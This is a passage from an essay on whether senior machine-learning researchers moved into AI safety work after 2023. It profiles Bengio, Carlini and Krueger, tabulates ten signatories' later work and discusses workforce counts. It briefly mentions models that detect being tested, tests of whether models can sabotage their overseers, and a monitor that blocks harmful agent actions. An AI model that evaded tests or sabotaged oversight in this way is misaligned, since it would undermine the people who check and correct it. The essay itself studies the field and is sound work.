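Half of the ten had already worked on safety or something close to it. Carlini co-wrote the 2021 research agenda that did not discuss extinction. Dragan had worked with Russell and Hadfield-Menell on when a machine would let people switch it off. Kolter and Madry had spent years trying to protect image classifiers from deliberately altered inputs, and Gal had studied how to measure a neural network's uncertainty about its answers. The new posts that Gal, Kolter, Madry and Dragan took show that companies and governments wanted established academics, but all four were using expertise they already had.

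The Center for AI Safety's statement could not have caused Grosse's move, because he was already at Anthropic when he signed it. The list of signatories gives his affiliation as "University of Toronto and Anthropic" and Samuel Bowman's as "NYU and Anthropic". Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas who also signed, had joined OpenAI to work on safety in 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out.

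Madry's post did not last. OpenAI moved him to work on reasoning in July 2024, after about nine months.

That leaves Bengio, Duvenaud and Barak, who took up safety research after 2022 with little or no previous work in it. Three is a small number, but less famous researchers could have made the same change without newspapers reporting it.

Joining a company with a reputation for safety doesn't make someone a safety researcher. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reports one of the most prominent moves of 2026. Jumper won his Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, and he could do similar work at Anthropic.

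### Bengio's new research

Bengio changed his work more than anyone else in the table. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that the organization came out of a "new scientific direction" he took in 2023, after the progress of language models alarmed him. He told Fortune (2026) that he felt "desperate" at the time and "had no notion of how we could fix the problem". He had reached this view before the May 2023 statement, so the statement cannot have caused it.

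Bengio proposes a system called the Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Most language models learn to imitate what people write, but the Scientist AI would treat a piece of writing as evidence about the person who wrote it. If a company's website says that its bridge is safe, the system would record that somebody wrote this and consider whether they wrote it because the bridge is safe, because the company is mistaken, or because the company is lying. It would then give a probability that the bridge is safe. Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

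Such a system could serve as a guard for other AIs. When an AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and a simple rule blocks it if the probability is too high. The guard would need no memory or aims, which should make it less likely to help the agent deceive people. But it would have to predict harm well in situations that neither it nor anyone else had seen, which is among the hardest tasks for a machine-learning system.

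By January 2026 Bengio had become "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. Fortune attributes the change to a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough. Other researchers will probably want to see a working system before they share his confidence.

When Yoshua Bengio launched the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, he planned to give up his post as scientific director of Mila, the Montreal institute he had made one of the world's largest academic centres for deep learning, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. LawZero had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million in June 2025, Waters (2025) reported in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*. The donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

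Few professors could copy Bengio. His nonprofit's $30 million was about sixty times Hendrycks's estimate of an ordinary American grant, and Bengio told Axios it would pay for only about 18 months of basic research (*AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, 2025). He also had tenure, a Turing Award and more citations than any other computer scientist, so a failed project would do him little harm. His plan relies on the kind of probabilistic reasoning he was already working on, so he could use some of what he already knew.

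### Carlini's change of mind

Carlini changed his opinion and his employer but kept working on the same subject. In 2019 OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss GPT-2, an early language model that it thought might be dangerous. Carlini represented Google and planned to argue that this caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) writes that he was right about GPT-2 for the wrong reason. In his account, the model did no damage because it was not capable enough, and the people at the dinner who worried about its successors had the better argument.

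Carlini also writes that he "was not worried five years ago", which would be 2020, yet he co-authored *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021. Evidently, a researcher could do respected safety work without much fear of advanced AI, since protecting a model from attackers is useful anyway. Motives are therefore hard to infer from publications, and a count of safety papers would not show that Carlini changed his mind about the danger.

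The models' progress persuaded him. His main worries are about systems only somewhat better than those of 2025: personalised fraud on a huge scale, surveillance that needs no human watchers, unreliable systems that companies install because they are cheap, and job losses. He gave at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% within five years unless governments or others intervened. He considers extinction less likely than any of these and expects it later, if at all.

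Carlini also writes that although Turing Award winners had signed the pause letter, "most people basically just laughed at it". This is one man's impression, and the letter called for a halt to development, which is a much bigger request than respect for a research topic. Still, he knew the field's leading researchers well and had become worried himself, so he had no obvious reason to belittle the letter's effect.

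Carlini left Google DeepMind in March 2025 for a different reason. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) says that it had become harder and harder to get approval to publish research on security and privacy, and that he had managed it only by forcing papers through. Transformer's two unnamed sources had made a similar complaint about OpenAI. Carlini's complaint is signed and concerns a different company, so the problem was probably not limited to OpenAI.

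Carlini could spend a year at Anthropic, join a new security nonprofit that several funders had shown interest in, or take a faculty post, which he considered only "briefly". He chose Anthropic because he could influence models before their release, because he thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and because he could leave after two months if he disliked it. He stayed longer than the planned year. In 2026 the software developer and blogger Willison relayed a report that Carlini and two colleagues were to meet the US Commerce Department on Anthropic's behalf.

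Carlini's reasoning is almost the opposite of Krueger's in 2021. Krueger wanted to train other researchers and speak freely, while Carlini wanted to do experiments himself, on the largest models, without committing to anything for long. If many good safety researchers think as Carlini does, universities will find it hard to attract them even when hiring committees want them.

### Krueger's turn to the public

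Krueger was already worried about extinction before he entered the field, so he is not a convert. Since 2023 he has moved from research towards public advocacy. He left the UK's AI Safety Institute in early 2024, after six months helping to set it up. In a 2026 interview with Henri Mattila, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, he said that he could not continue his public outreach there, and that the institute's technical research and safety testing did not seem adequate to the danger. He thinks such tests give false assurance, especially when a model can detect that it is being tested.

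Another senior researcher, who was leaving AISI for family reasons, thought much better of it. Their farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, calls it an extremely impactful place to work, particularly for people qualified to direct research. The two writers wanted different things. A government institute can give senior scientists staff and access to models, but it will rarely let them campaign.

On 7 November 2025, Krueger announced Evitable, a nonprofit whose name means "not inevitable". It wants governments to agree to get rid of the most advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. In his launch post, *AI is not inevitable*, he describes the barriers as "political, not technical". Evitable began with his own money and about $40,000 in tentative pledges. It planned to make the 2026 US midterm elections a kind of referendum on whether companies should keep developing frontier AI. By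 September 2026, Krueger was telling Canadian television that merely slowing down would not prevent a disaster (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*).

He gave up on a purely technical solution partly because of an argument in a paper on "gradual disempowerment" that he wrote with Duvenaud and others. They argue that companies and governments serve people's interests to some extent because they need people to run them. Once AI makes better decisions, an organisation that keeps humans in charge will lose to one that doesn't. Money and power then go to those who hand over control soonest, but they no longer really decide how to use them. This can happen without any single AI going rogue, so better alignment training alone may not prevent it.

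Mattila doubts that it would go so far. He points out that people are very good at resisting technology, even when it would benefit them, and that controls on AI would give governments extraordinary power over information and private business. Krueger replies that those who refuse AI will become weaker than those who use it. He agrees that monitoring everyone's computer use would be dangerous, and he prefers removing the chips because that would leave ordinary computers alone. His reply explains his choice of policy well, but it supports less well the claim that competition would remove people from every important decision, since voters and courts could forbid that in particular areas without banning advanced AI altogether.

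Evitable says in its appeal for donations that most current work in AI safety is unlikely to be enough if alignment turns out to be hard. It also lists damage to the AI safety community's reputation among the ways its campaign could backfire. Academics who already suspected that safety research was activism might well see a professor's campaign to abolish advanced chips as confirmation. Others may find ordinary interpretability papers moderate by comparison. There is no evidence yet of either reaction.

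Krueger is still in academia. Mila lists him as an assistant professor in Montreal with a Canada CIFAR AI Chair (*David Scott Krueger*), and Schmidt Sciences includes him in its programme on trustworthy AI (*David Krueger*).

### Ten people who signed

A list of senior researchers who moved into safety proves little without knowing how many could have moved. Wills found more than 16,000 academics on the web pages of computer science departments. If one in ten of them works mainly on machine learning, and only 1% of those 1,600 change topic each year for ordinary reasons, such as boredom or a new colleague, that is 16 changes a year. Three famous researchers turning to safety over three years could easily be part of this ordinary turnover.

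The signatories of the 2023 statement are a better group to start from, because they had already expressed concern publicly. The table lists ten machine-learning professors who signed it and were previously known for work in other areas, in the statement's order. It gives a prominent example of what each has worked on since.

| Signatory | Field before the statement | Prominent later work |
|---|---|---|
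| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning | Safe AI design at LawZero |
| David Silver | Reinforcement learning | An argument that AI should learn from its own experience more than from human data |
| Diyi Yang | Language and society | A paper on persuading chatbots to break their rules |
| Phillip Isola | Computer vision | Evidence that different models come to represent the world in similar ways |
| Frank Hutter | Automated machine learning | A model that makes predictions from small tables of data |
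| Victor Veitch | Causal inference | How language models represent concepts |
| Jakob Foerster | Learning among several agents | A paper on automated red-teaming |
| David Duvenaud | Probabilistic models | Tests of whether models can sabotage the people overseeing them |
| Chris Maddison | Probabilistic models | A paper on testing AI agents with simulated tools |
| Elad Hazan | Optimisation | New designs for sequence models, and a paper on debate between AIs |

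Bengio and Duvenaud made safety their main subject. Yang, Veitch, Foerster, Maddison and Hazan each co-wrote at least one paper on safety or interpretability while continuing with other work. The best-known later work of Silver, Isola and Hutter is on other subjects. Hutter did join Bengio, Hinton and others in a 2024 article in *Science* about managing extreme risks from AI, but co-writing one such article is closer to signing a second statement than to changing fields.

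The share who moved is probably lower in the profession as a whole than among these ten signatories, because people who signed were more sympathetic than their colleagues and these ten are prominent enough for their later work to be easy to trace. A complete reading of their publications might find a safety paper or two by Silver, Isola or Hutter. The five who added a project might have done so without any warnings. For example, someone who studies language and persuasion, as Yang does, would naturally wonder in 2024 whether persuasion works on chatbots.

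Even so, researchers in this small group most often added a safety project to their existing work, as one would expect from the growth in papers. This is also much easier for a professor than changing subject.

### Why most stayed where they were

Some researchers stayed out because, like LeCun, they think the danger is slight. Better funding or kinder reviewers would not change this.

Others were put off by the way people argued for safety. Carlini describes "entirely reasonable researchers" who hear arguments about extinction, think of science fiction, and then dismiss nearer and more likely dangers too. He would rather begin with fraud or unemployment and then move on to more extreme risks. His advice resembles the strategy of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

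A researcher can also accept that the danger is real but decide that someone else should work on it. Many respondents to Grace's 2023 survey seem to have thought this way about alignment. That is a reasonable position for an expert in, say, medical imaging, who can do a lot of good in that field and might contribute little to alignment for several years.

Silver signed a statement about extinction but has continued since 2023 to develop more capable learning systems. His career is a good example of how little a signature predicts about someone's research. He broke no promise, because signing committed him to very little. Perhaps he thinks that careful people should build the technology first, or that others will build it anyway. His reason doesn't matter for counting the researchers who moved into safety.

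### How many people work on safety

A tally from September 2025 put the AI safety field at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same compiler had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical workforce therefore doubled in three years while the non-technical workforce grew fivefold, which suggests that the attention AI safety received in 2023 did more to expand policy organisations than laboratories.

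The technical workforce had started growing quickly around 2020. A curve fitted to the 2022 figures predicted 484 technical workers in 2025, but the new tally was 620, or 28% more. The warnings, the new money or the new models may have caused part of that excess, but some of it comes from organisations that the first tally missed.

These figures count people at organisations known for safety, rather than people doing safety research. The compiler found the organisations with an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. The technical list includes one training organisation twice and gives the UK's institute 50 people, less than half the technical staff it now reports. Readers pointed out that Chinese institutes were missing, as were university programmes that call their work "responsible AI". One academic who works on technical safety objected that many colleagues work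 only on that but never describe themselves as safety researchers. The figures also overcount. An employee of one Cambridge research centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the risks in question.

University groups account for roughly 130 of the 620 technical workers, or 21%. Of the 30 technical organisations that the compiler dates to 2023 or later, only one is plainly a professor's research group, Shi Feng's three-person group at George Washington University. At least eleven professors who signed the 2023 statement lead or once led university groups on the list, and all of those groups date from 2022 or earlier. Some of the dates are rough, but they show clearly enough that hardly any established professor set up a recognised safety group after the warnings.

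In 2023, a doctoral student in Amsterdam had instead predicted that academia's share of safety research would grow, because most people who decide to do research are in universities and most funders regard university research as the normal kind. One faculty member at Amsterdam was already planning a course, and at least four more were reading about the subject with open minds.

This forecast failed by the workforce tally, since the new jobs were mostly in nonprofits, start-ups and government. It did much better by the count of conference papers, because people with no identifiable link to the field's own organisations or funders, many of them surely academics, wrote most of the safety papers in 2026. Academics took up safety topics in large numbers without joining the safety community, so a list of that community's organisations leaves them out. Readers of the forecast also correctly expected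 professors to prefer robustness and interpretability to the problem of aligning a fully autonomous system.

### What companies offer

Researchers were leaving universities for companies long before 2023, for reasons unrelated to safety. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes a study that linked publication records with US Census data on employers and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers. The share of them working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

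The top 1% of earners in industry made $595,000 in 2001 and later $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars. Top academics' pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew from about two to one to nearly five to one. Moves into industry sped up after 2017, when Google researchers published the design that modern language models depend on. Most of the additional moves were by young researchers, so universities were losing people before they could become senior.

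Companies also have the computing power. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told the magazine that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". A professor who goes to Anthropic or OpenAI to work on safety may therefore want the pay, the computing power or the models as much as the chance to prevent a catastrophe. An outsider can't tell from the employer's name which of these motives mattered, and the professor may not be sure either.

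Such moves also distort the record of who works on safety. Researchers who left academia for good published 65% fewer papers a year afterwards, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. If the same is true of safety researchers, a professor who wrote ten papers a year, one of them on safety, might write three or four at a company, all on safety. A count of safety papers would rise by only two or three a year, although the field had gained a full-time senior researcher. The study covers all AI researchers and its employment data end before the warnings, so this is only a guess about safety.

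### A study that would settle it

A proper test would begin with a fixed group of established authors, such as everyone with at least ten papers at the main conferences between 2015 and 2020, excluding those who had already written more than one on safety. Choosing the group before looking at its members' later work would avoid including people because they had moved into safety, which is the problem with any list of famous cases.

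The next step is to calculate the share of each person's papers that concerned safety in every year from 2018 to 2026. The study also needs a definition of moving into safety that is fixed in advance, such as safety making up at least half of someone's papers for three consecutive years. That threshold would exclude people who wrote a single safety paper with a student.

The comparison group would be newcomers, meaning researchers who began publishing after 2020. Silva and Oduro found that safety rose from 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 to 6.4% in 2025, a gain of 4.9 percentage points. Suppose that established authors wrote 40% of the papers in 2025 and that their safety share had risen from 1.5% to 4%, while newcomers wrote the other 60% and had a safety share of 8%. This would give the observed total of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4%, but the change among established authors would account for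 only 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 point of the gain, and newcomers would account for the other 3.9. The field would then have grown mainly because new people entered machine learning, with few senior researchers changing their minds. The figures for the two groups are invented, and the real ones could show the opposite.

Supervision makes the calculation harder because most papers have both a student and a professor as authors. Machine-learning papers usually list the supervisor last, so the study could analyse last-author papers separately and check whether the professor kept working on safety after the student graduated. It should also calculate safety's share of language-model papers alone. If one in ten language-model papers concerns safety, a vision researcher who switched to language models would write some safety papers without any particular interest in safety. For researchers who left for companies,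 the study would have to count technical reports as well as conference papers.

None of this would show whether the warnings caused the moves. A study could test this by comparing Hinton's and Bengio's former co-authors with researchers of similar age, field and record who had no connection with either. If endorsement by eminent people matters, the co-authors should have turned to safety more often than the others after spring 2023, but not before. The comparison would be imperfect because former colleagues may have heard the arguments in private.

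Most of the data already exist. Silva and Oduro have classified the papers from 2020 to 2025, and the conferences publish authors' names. The main remaining work is to classify papers from earlier and later years and to distinguish between people who share a name. A professor who moved into safety in the autumn of 2023 could not have met the three-year test before the autumn of 2026.
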